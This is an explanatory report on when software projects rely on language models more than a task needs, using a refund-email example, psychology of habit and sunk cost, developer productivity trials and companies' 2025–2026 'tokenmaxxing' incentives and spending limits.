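# Overreliance on language models in software projects: why designs drift toward AI and what it costs

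## When does using a language model become overreliance?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or actions in response to instructions. Most people use one through a chat window such as ChatGPT or Claude. Software developers also build language models into their programs to read documents, sort messages, fill in forms and sometimes choose what the program does next. Language models are the only software that does some of these jobs well. Programmers have done others for decades with a few lines of code, and developers regularly complain that projects now use language models for these too, often because the model had already proved useful for a related task. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the details of each design.

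A program uses a language model by making a model call, which means sending a request and waiting for the answer. The text it sends is the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and whatever the case at hand requires, such as a customer's email. Providers measure and bill use in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word. Ordinary code follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, and it gives the same output for the same input. For example, a line of code that halves a price will do so on every run until somebody edits it. A model call can return different answers to the same prompt on different days.

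### A shop that answers refund emails

Suppose customers email an online shop to ask for their money back. Handling each email takes five steps: extract the order number, classify the request (a refund, an exchange, a late parcel), look up the order, apply the refund rule to compute the amount, and write the reply. The rule grants the full price within 30 days of delivery, half up to day 60, and nothing after that. The shop could build the system with one model call per email or with five.

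| Step | One model call | Five model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the order number | Ordinary code searches for the shop's number format and asks the customer if it finds none | A model reads the email and returns the number |
| Classify the request | A model reads the email and returns one label from a fixed list | A model reads the email and returns one label from a fixed list |
| Look up the order | Ordinary code fetches the record with that number | A model receives a list of recent orders and picks the matching one |
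| Apply the rule, compute the amount | Ordinary code compares two dates and does the arithmetic | A model receives the written policy and the order and returns an amount |
| Write the reply | Ordinary code fills in a template | A model composes the message |

Both versions are workflows, because code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, even where a step is a model call. To use an agent instead, the shop would give a model the email, a goal and a set of tools (search the orders, issue a refund, send a message), and the model would choose which tool to use next and when to stop. The distinction comes from *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide lists customer support as a promising use for agents because such conversations change direction and need outside information, though it adds that ordinary code can issue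 the refund. The five-call workflow and the agent are both AI-centred designs, in which model calls do most of the steps or decide which step comes next.

The table describes run time, when the system is handling real emails. At build time, when developers are still writing the software, they can use a language model heavily without leaving any model calls in the result. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, advises developers who can write a function for a task to do that instead of using an agent, and adds that AI can help them write it. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a system built this way. A model generates the business logic once, using about 9,600 tokens, and the code has to pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy. After that, it can process cases with no further model fees. According to *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), the advantage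 is that an analyst can read, test and correct the code, which runs the same way every time once validated. A shop could therefore have AI write all of its software and still avoid using a model for any step that doesn't need one.

### A definition by comparison

Design overreliance means giving a step to a model when a simpler method, the baseline, would meet the need at least as well. The comparison has to include the accuracy, money, delay, upkeep and development time of both versions. The number of model calls in a system isn't enough to show overreliance, because a system with one unjustified call relies on the model too much, while a system with five justified calls does not.

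The look-up step does not need a language model. Once the system has the order number, a database query returns the right record or reports that none exists. A model picking from a list cannot be more accurate than an exact match, and may be less accurate. It is also slower. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) timed models against ordinary programs on formal-language tasks, which involve handling strings of symbols under exact rules, and found the models 10,000 to 350,000 times slower and far less reliable. Such tasks suit ordinary programs about as well as any could, so the ratio is a poor guide to how models compare at reading a customer's email. It is more relevant to finding a record by its number, which also follows an exact rule.

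Classification is harder to judge. Customers who want a refund may write "money back, please" or three paragraphs about a kettle without using the word "refund", so a list of keywords will miss some of them. A middle option is to train a small conventional classifier on the shop's past emails. Thoughtworks' *Overenthusiastic LLM use* (2024) gives classification as one of two examples of work that older language-processing methods do more cheaply and easily. But it also notes that developers can often get a model-based solution working quickly and without years of machine-learning experience. Development time matters, and the shop may have no labelled emails to train on. The shop would have to compare the options before anyone could call using a language model here overuse.

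Using a language model can be overreliance for one step of a system and appropriate for the next. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* describes an agent built to read security alerts, keep only the critical ones, work out which colleagues owned the affected code and notify them. The agent kept letting through some high-severity alerts and the occasional medium one, even after its author repeatedly rewrote the prompt, with instructions in capital letters. Each alert already had its severity in a labelled field, so a short script now reads that field and discards every alert that isn't critical. The author reports that the script works every time. The model still finds the owners, a task it did well and one that requires looking through ownership files and recent changes and making a judgement. This is one person's report on one system, but the comparison is unusually clean because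 the author ran both methods on the same step.

### The same step in two projects

Whether a step is overreliance also depends on how often it runs. Suppose each model call in the refund system sends 1,000 tokens and gets 200 back. At the prices OpenAI listed in autumn 2026, a call costs about 0.02 cents on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current flagship model, and 2 cents on GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive one. A founder who runs the five-call version on ten emails, to show investors how the system might work, pays about one cent on Luna or one dollar on Astra. Writing the look-up and the date rule in ordinary code would take perhaps an hour, which costs more. The founder is also watching the results and can run the system again if the model gets an amount wrong. The five-call design is sensible here, even for the steps that ordinary code would do better, because nobody will need those steps after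 the demonstration.

For a payments service that handles a million such emails a day, five calls per email cost $1,000 a day on Luna and $100,000 on Astra, compared with $200 and $20,000 for the one-call version. Errors also grow with volume. If the model computes one amount in 10,000 wrongly, the founder will probably never see an error, but the service will send out a hundred wrong refunds every day. Ordinary code can be wrong too, but a mistake in the date rule is the same each time, so a programmer can fix it once for every customer. At this volume, the hour of programming pays for itself within a morning, and using a model to compare two dates is design overreliance by any definition.

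*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial-data company used language models to help move thousands of code repositories to newer tools. Early on, a model sorted each Python package into a category that determined how to migrate it. The team replaced this step with a look-up in a prepared registry because the model could put the same package in different categories on different runs, failures were hard to debug, and calling a model for every package was wasteful when the company's own records already held the answer. For categories with about twenty repositories or fewer, however, the team judged custom development not worth the effort and used a generic prompt instead.

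The Bloomberg team also gave work back to the model. When it moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.6, it relaxed some of the ordinary code it had written to compensate for the earlier model's unreliable analysis of which libraries a program uses. The team reported that the boundary between code and model moved "in both directions". A judgement of overreliance can therefore become outdated as models improve or prices change. Before OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), the refund call above would have cost about eleven times what it costs on GPT-6 Luna. A lower price doesn't justify using a model for the look-up step, where the baseline is exact and nearly free, but it can easily justify using one for classification.

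Sometimes the alternative to using a model is that nobody does the work. Andrew's March 2026 essay *Do you need AI for that?* compares people who want AI for everything to people who would want a spreadsheet for everything, and calls the overuse wasteful. But Andrew, whose work includes keeping a web browser's documentation up to date, also describes small repairs that there is no staff to make. If a model correctly found and fixed even half of them, with safeguards against its errors, that would be an improvement over leaving them undone. An error rate too high for refund amounts may be acceptable for these repairs.

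### Other meanings of overreliance

Most research uses the word "overreliance" differently, to describe the behaviour of the person who receives a model's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats this as the typical definition. This report calls this user overreliance, meaning that someone accepts a model's output without checking it as carefully as the model's error rate requires. One of its causes is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. In the refund shop, a clerk who approves every proposed amount without reading it is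 overrelying as a user.

User overreliance and design overreliance can each occur without the other. If a model picks the right order from the list a million times in a row, no user has accepted a wrong output, but the design has still wasted money on every call. A model may also be the best choice overall for the classification step while the clerk trusts its labels far too much. The phrase about delegating decisions comes close to covering both problems, since a designer who assigns a step to a model is also delegating. But researchers who study users ask whether the person should have trusted the system, while the design question is whether a simpler system would have been enough.

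In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called operators' overreliance on automation "misuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and added that abuse can promote misuse. Abuse resembles design overreliance, but it concerns automation's effects on the people who work with it, so a model call that no human ever sees could be unnecessary without being abuse in this sense.

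Employees' heavy use of AI tools is a separate matter from overreliance in a product's design. A programmer may consult a coding assistant all day, or a clerk may draft every message with a chatbot, while the company's product contains no model calls. Researchers study whether such use makes people work faster or lose skills. In an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they had access to AI tools from early 2025. That result has no bearing on whether a refund system should use a model to compute amounts.

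### What researchers have studied

Most published evidence concerns users' trust in AI and the AI tools employees use. For their overview, Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to identify cases where people relied on AI without adequate verification among 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Such a database would not include a needless model call that works. Research on the software itself is more relevant, but it tends to start after the decision to use a model. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 open-source systems for nine poor practices, including failing to fix the model's version and failing to request structured output, and found at least one in 73.5% of the systems. All nine concern how a program calls a model, not whether it needs to. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*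 (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements work, in which a team settles what a system must do, received the least attention, and that evidence from real engineering work was limited.

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) draws on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations. In deciding whether to use a model, they mainly considered whether it could serve as a tool under clear human control or would become something like a teammate with unclear authority. The interviews help explain how people decide, but they do not measure how often those decisions go wrong.

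*Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* (Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper from the University of Turku in Finland, states the complaint directly. It describes a trend towards using AI agents "to solve all problems" and argues that language models should solve some problems and not others. It draws on earlier studies and does not count projects, so it is better evidence of the worry than of the trend's size. It cites an MIT report in which only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reached successful use, but a failed AI tool does not show that a simpler method would have succeeded. Most of its worked recommendations are about using agents to build software, not about using language models in the finished software.

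Rytilahti and colleagues also argue, more originally, that the developer's background matters as much as the problem. They sort people into those with strong technical knowledge, those with some, and "citizen developers", who build software with AI tools but have little or no professional training. Someone with a strong background can inspect and repair the intermediate steps of an agent's work, while a citizen developer can assess only the output. Their recommendations therefore differ by group. All three gain from using AI to make prototypes, but an AI quality check helps only the technical groups and is useless or harmful for people who cannot evaluate its findings.

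The argument also applies to design overreliance, perhaps more strongly than in its original setting. A programmer looking at the refund system sees that the third step is one database query, but someone who has never written a query sees an email going in and a reply coming out, and has no baseline to compare the model with. A language model could write the query for that person in seconds at build time, but the person would first have to know to ask for one.

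## Why does one successful use of a language model lead to the next?

The first model call in a project takes more work to add than later ones. Someone has to open an account with a provider, get permission to send it customer data, and write code to handle slow or failed requests. After that, adding another call takes little work, whether or not the step needs a model. As a result, even developers with no special enthusiasm for AI can start to drift, gradually extending model calls to more steps without comparing the alternatives again. Psychologists have also described several habits of mind that could keep this drift going.

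### From the first call to the rewrite

No published study seems to have followed projects through this process, but the shop that answers refund emails shows how it could happen. Suppose the shop begins with one model call that labels each email as a refund, an exchange or a late parcel. The developer tries it on ten emails in front of colleagues, and all ten labels are right. But ten emails are too few to estimate the error rate, and nobody has built a simpler classifier for comparison.

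Next, the shop wants to compute refund amounts. The project now has an access key (the secret code that identifies the shop to the provider), a library for sending requests, and a working prompt to copy. Suppose setting these up took half a day. Adding a second call now takes five minutes, while writing and testing the date rule in ordinary code would take an hour. If the shop had started with this step, ordinary code would have been quicker by several hours. The first call made the model the faster option to build, but it didn't change how the two options compare at run time. The developer sees the 55 minutes saved, but the running cost comes later and depends on volume.

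The rule then moves from code into the prompt. When the shop decides to give loyal customers 45 days instead of 30, a manager can add a sentence to the prompt and try it on a few emails without involving a programmer. This is an advantage, but an English sentence can seem clear without specifying whether day 45 counts. A programmer would have had to choose between "less than" and "at most", and would probably have asked. The new sentence may also change how the model treats other customers, and a few trial emails are unlikely to reveal that.

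With half a dozen prompts to manage, the developer adopts a framework, a package of ready-made code that stores prompts, passes the output of one call to the next and retries failures. The project becomes tidier and every call appears in a log. Less obviously, the framework also changes which kind of step is easiest to add. A new prompt may need only a filled-in template, while the developer has to adapt a plain function to the framework's format. This encourages prompts but doesn't force the developer to use them, since such packages generally accept ordinary functions too.

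Eventually somebody asks why the system needs a language model to compare two dates. By then the refund policy exists only in prompts, later steps depend on the form of the model's answers, and nobody remembers which prompt instructions were added to fix which complaints. Programmers call such accumulated future work technical debt. Removing the model would mean a rewrite, which the developer is told would take several weeks and replace something that mostly works.

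Although that quote covers the whole system, a single step may still be easy to reverse. The developer of the security-alert agent described earlier replaced one filter with a short script and left the rest to the model. Rewrites are also getting easier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, although slower code review offset part of the gain from agents.

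### An engineer who went back to code

An engineer describes part of this process on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site. The engineer spent a year building software that operates the web pages of large companies' internal systems, and at first used language models for "almost everything", reasoning that a model able to understand a page could handle whatever appeared on it. The engineer then spent weeks on model-based solutions to problems that a simple scraper, which reads fixed positions on a page, could have solved in an afternoon.

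The unpredictable engineering work was a bigger problem than the fee for each call. The engineer knew what a script would involve, which was writing it, testing it, shipping it, and repairing it when a page changed. With a model, the engineer could spend a week writing tests and adjusting prompts and still not reach the reliability the system needed. Failures also took longer to trace. The engineer now uses models where the wording varies, for example to recognise that "Location: Country" and "In which country do you currently reside?" ask for the same thing. The engineer recommends an existing library for turning a postcode into a city name, since it is free and exact.

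Habit was only part of the reason. The engineer was also deliberately "building for the future", and still expects models to replace most hand-written rules eventually. Someone who believes that may accept a worse design today to avoid rebuilding it next year, which could turn out well if models improve quickly enough.

The engineer in the HackerNoon account worries most about teams that surround a model with so many safeguards and workarounds that a better model brings them no benefit. A project can therefore become locked into an old way of using models, as well as into using models in general. The engineer recommends starting with fixed code where that makes sense and keeping each step replaceable. This is one person's recollection, without measurements, but it matches the security-alert case in that both engineers already knew how to write the simpler version and still used a model first.

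### The law of the instrument

This behaviour is usually called the law of the instrument. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the phrase in a 1962 speech to education researchers and in print in 1964, saying that if you give a small boy a hammer, he will find that everything needs pounding. He was warning scientists that a method does not suit every problem just because they are trained in it or have it to hand. The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the idea its best-known form in *The Psychology of Science* (1966), after describing an automatic car wash that washed cars well but treated everything else that entered it as a car. By 1998 software engineers had their own term, the "golden hammer", for a familiar technology applied to one problem after another.

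Kaplan also argued that scientists tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. A shop can accurately describe its refund step as either "compare the delivery date with today's date" or "read our policy and decide what this customer is owed". The second sounds like a job for a language model, and a team that already has one running is more likely to think of the refund step that way.

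In *Why AI Fails to Solve Problems*, Mawhorter (2025) makes the same complaint about current AI projects. Mawhorter argues that too many start with a new tool and look for things it can do, when they should start with a problem and look for the tool that suits it best. Mawhorter suspects that many developers care more about the thrill and prestige of new technology than about the problem. The paper is a polemic against what Mawhorter calls the "AI Hype Movement", and it doesn't count how many projects start this way.

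Kaplan and Maslow didn't test the law experimentally either, and it is too loose to predict much. Developers also know how to write functions and query databases, so the law doesn't explain why they would overuse language models in particular. The change in how much work it takes to build a feature, together with the model's unusual range, is a better explanation. A language model returns a plausible answer to almost any request, so the developer gets little warning when it is a poor fit.

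### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published experiments in 1942 that come closer to a test. He asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. One group worked through five practice problems that all had this solution, B − A − 2C. A control group skipped the practice.

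Both groups then received problems that also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the practised method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but so does adding the first jar to the third (15 + 3). Most of the practised group used the long method, while almost everyone in the control group used the short one. When a method that has worked before keeps people from using a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect.

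Luchins also included a problem that the practised method could not solve. One such problem, from a version of the task used in *Mind the Trap*, has jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The old formula gives 9, but the answer is 14 − 8. Many people who had practised the formula failed problems of this kind. Time pressure made the effect much stronger. When experimenters told schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 98% kept to the long method on the test problems and 97% failed the one it could not solve. Without the pressure, the figures were 70% and 58%.

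People may not notice that this is happening to them. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarizes later research in which participants searching for an alternative still tend to begin with the wrong jar, and eye-tracking suggests that those who never find the short method keep focusing on the jars the old one uses. Warnings have had mixed results. After Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half used the simplest solution on the remaining problems. But Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running such experiments, reports that most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had failed.

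Drift resembles these experiments. Several steps in a row can be solved by writing a prompt, but the next has a shorter solution. The deadline pressure common in software projects resembles the condition in which Luchins found the strongest effect. The settings also differ in important ways. Participants worked alone on puzzles for a few minutes, while software teams have weeks, colleagues who review their work, and bills that show what each method costs.

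### A few good demonstrations

The ten emails that went well in the shop's first demonstration are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that mislabels one email in 20 will still label all ten correctly about 60% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 300 emails in a row with no mistakes. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even research psychologists put too much trust in small samples, a mistake they called belief in the "law of small numbers".

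The other problem is selection, which more emails of the same kind would not solve. The shop tried a model on classification first because models are good at reading varied wording, so success there is a poor guide to how a model would do at date arithmetic. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had a similar problem when it analysed 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent. Staff mostly used the agent where they expected it to succeed, so a high success rate in the records could not show how it would do on the tasks they had not given it.

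A single impressive result can also shape expectations across an industry. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that the productivity figure its sources repeat most often, 55% faster work with GitHub's Copilot assistant, comes from one exercise. GitHub's researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server in JavaScript, which took about two hours. The finding may be sound for that task, but the task was small, self-contained and probably similar to much of the code the model had learned from, so it was close to a best case.

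### Money already spent

Sunk cost is the most common explanation for the last stage of drift, when a team keeps a design because of what it has already invested. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment in which a university theatre sold season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although both groups had already spent their money and had tickets to the same plays.

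A team makes this mistake if it keeps a model for comparing dates because it spent three months perfecting the prompt. Keeping the model because replacing it would take three weeks may not be a mistake, since that work is still ahead and belongs in the comparison. It is hard to tell from outside which reason is behind the decision, and team members may sincerely cite the three weeks when they are really moved by the three months. One check is to ask what the team would choose if it had inherited the same system yesterday. Replacing it would take just as long, but the team would feel no pride or regret about the time spent on the prompt.

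### Developers who felt faster than they were

Drift toward AI would correct itself if developers could tell when a model took more of their time than it saved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that they sometimes cannot, from a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025.

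Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

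The developers could tell which tasks would be long and which short. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time taken, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But they were wrong about the difference AI made. In ordinary work, nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers can't observe that difference. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which may also have misled them. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing output.

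Newer results suggest that the slowdown has ended. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. The uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

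Progress since then has been quick. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole.

People may still overestimate the benefit of AI, even if it no longer slows them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Part of that difference is reasonable, because people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered to do. But METR could check public output for two of the seven people who made the largest claims,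 and judged both claims overstated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity were more consistently positive than studies that measured it objectively.

When developers choose a design, their sense that the last model call saved time is weak evidence that it did, and weaker evidence that the next one will. The trials do not show that developers choose models for the wrong steps, because the participants were using AI to write code and were not asked whether the finished software should contain model calls. Even an accurate sense of the time saved would not settle whether to add a call, because one that is quick to add can still be the worse choice over years of use.

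If coding tools now save time, as the later results suggest, they save it on ordinary code too, which weakens one cause of drift. The date rule that took an hour to write by hand may take five minutes with an assistant, in which case the second model call is no longer faster to add.

### When reusing the model makes sense

None of the experiments on habit, small samples or sunk cost studied how people choose a software architecture. Using them to explain drift toward AI relies on the plausible but untested assumption that professionals designing a system over months behave like people solving puzzles or using theatre tickets.

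Reusing a familiar tool is also often the right decision. Learning another takes time, and so does maintaining it after the person who chose it has left. Suppose the refund shop wants to sort complaints by urgency. A small conventional classifier might be cheaper to run, but the shop would need labelled examples, a new library and someone who understands both. If it handles 50 emails a day, the model it already uses is probably the better choice, even if a specialist would have picked the classifier. Rytilahti and colleagues cite research suggesting that professionals adopt AI tools mainly based on how well the tools fit the way they already work, which could reflect either inertia or good sense.

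Some psychologists now interpret Luchins's results similarly. Binz and Schulz (2021) revisited his data using resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Looking for a shorter method takes some of both, and after five problems with the same solution it is reasonable to expect a sixth. On this view the habit is a good policy that sometimes gives a poor answer. Trying a new tool widely before anyone knows its limits can also be reasonable. In 1963 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby cited the law of the instrument and conceded that the computer program might be the current hammer, but argued that researchers had to try it because nobody could judge its value by speculation alone.

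These defences apply only when the alternative is hard to find or learn. A company with no machine-learning experience would have to learn a good deal to build a classifier. But a programmer who uses a model to find an order by its number already knows how to write the database query, much as Luchins's participants already knew how to add 15 and 3. The effort of learning cannot justify that programmer's model call, so habit is a more likely explanation.

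An experiment modeled on Luchins's could separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask one group of developers to build several steps that need a language model, and then a step that a single line of code could handle. A control group would start with that last step, with the same model already set up so that adding a call was equally easy for both groups. If the first group used the model for that step far more often, the ease of adding a call could not explain the difference.

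## What incentives push companies to put AI into more of their work and products?

Developers also add model calls because somebody rewards them for it. An employer may grade staff on how much AI they use, and investors may pay more for a company that says its product runs on AI. The best-documented incentives are those for employees to use AI tools at large technology firms, where a craze for high usage began and collapsed within about a year. There is less evidence about incentives to add AI to the products that companies sell, and most of it is indirect.

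### The rise of tokenmaxxing

By the middle of 2025, some companies required staff to work with AI, including Shopify, Box and Duolingo, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* (2025). Shopify, which makes software for online shops, also ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this was probably the first such leaderboard.

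Some companies then began to include AI use in performance reviews. In November 2025, Meta's head of people told staff that using AI to deliver results was now a "core expectation" and that reviews would assess how they did it, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. Google began counting AI use in software engineers' reviews in 2026, according to *Google, Meta, Amazon* (Barth, 2026). The pressure later spread to Google's non-technical staff. Two sales employees said some people had informal quotas for weekly AI use, People Matters reported.

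People called the result "tokenmaxxing", meaning using as many tokens as possible. The best-known example was "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that a Meta employee built on the company's internal network. It covered more than 85,000 workers and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) put total use at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The average was about 700 million tokens per worker, or more than 500 million words. That is more than anyone could type or read in a month, so most of it probably came from agents, which resend much of the same text with every model call.

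Executives encouraged heavy spending on tokens. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so Huang had a financial interest in his advice. Roytburg (2026) points out in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were also heavily invested in the technology they were urging their staff to use.

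### Why a reward for tokens produces tokens

Token use can be a fair sign of experimentation as long as nobody rewards it. An engineer who uses many tokens is probably trying AI on many tasks, since there is little other reason to use them. A leaderboard that ranks engineers by token use gives them another reason, and the easiest way to climb it is to waste tokens. Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

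A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, even though the replies took ten times as long. The engineer also had AI build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use, and gave an agent tasks that would have been much faster to do by hand. The engineer did this because they were fairly new, worried about job security, and didn't want to appear to use too little AI.

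At Salesforce, one tool showed engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, which was $100 a month on the coding agent Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Another tool showed what their colleagues had spent. Many engineers looked up those figures and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even when the amount of useful work stays the same.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described how, when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. A company can count tokens automatically, but deciding whether a feature was worth building takes judgement. Tokens are also unusually easy to inflate, because an agent can run all night at the employer's expense. Gergely compares the token count to lines of code, an older measure of productivity that programmers could inflate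 by writing filler.

Employees may inflate their AI use even when their employer offers no reward for it. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it. Some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their scores. All these accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous employees, so they show that people at several firms inflated their use, but not what share of the tokens was wasted this way.

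### The bills and the reversal

Waste was only one reason that bills rose. Agents make many model calls for each task, and *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell sharply. Providers also changed how they charged. Anthropic had sold business subscriptions at $40 or $200 per user per month, which worked only if most people used a fraction of what they had paid for. It then began billing for tokens, a change that Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* attributes to agents.

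Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month. That is $4 million a month, which no manager had planned for. Press reports also repeated a story about a company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude, but it deserves little weight because the company is unnamed.

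Meta's leaderboard was the first to close, in April 2026. Its creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, citing leaked data. Amazon closed its leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*.

The American Bazaar reported that Uber told employees to use AI "as much as possible," ranked them on their use, and then spent its annual AI budget in four months. In response, Uber limited each employee's spending to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. The limit applies to each tool separately and covers only agentic coding software, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

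Uber limits how much its engineers can spend on AI tools, but the limit is high. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, calculates that an engineer who uses two tools can still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Willison is not surprised that Uber overspent its AI budget, since the company would have set it in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber's chief operating officer said the company had found no clear relationship between higher AI spending and successful products, but Uber would not let engineers spend this much if it believed the tools were useless.

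The consulting firm Accenture told senior staff that they could miss promotions if they didn't use AI. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked recording in which an Accenture strategist later said that internal data suggested non-engineers were the main source of token use. One common task was turning PDFs into presentation slides. By then, according to ITPro, the company wanted to discourage unnecessary use while leaving engineers plenty of tokens.

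### Limits in late 2026

By November 2026, large firms were promoting AI while limiting how much employees could spend on it. Mullick (2026) reported in *Apple cuts employee AI budgets amid rising costs* that Apple cut the daily allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100 for certain teams. Some non-engineers could end up with as little as $25. Apple was also encouraging employees to use AI more deeply in their work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026).

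Even after the cut, $200 a day allows about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days, almost three times Uber's limit for one tool. Some Apple employees said they had rarely used the full $300, and anyone who needs more can ask a senior executive for an exemption. Limits elsewhere vary widely. Tesla allows $200 a week. Accenture employees may spend only $29 a month on Claude, according to 404 Media. Moore (2026) reported in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* that Microsoft had introduced new limits by August. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies are also moving to smaller models and using routers, which send only the hardest requests to the most expensive model.

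These measures reduce the cost of AI use but don't address whether a task needs AI at all. Amazon's new metric has a similar gap. It replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which measure the AI-assisted code that the company puts into use. That is harder to fake than a token count, but an engineer who solves a problem without AI would still get no credit.

### The case for mandates

Requiring people to try AI can still be reasonable. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's incentives but also told Roytburg that people are "rigid in how they do things" and that most won't try something new without a reason. A Deloitte survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders supports this. Barth reports that workers' access to AI tools grew by 50% in a year, but fewer than 60% of those with access used them in their daily work.

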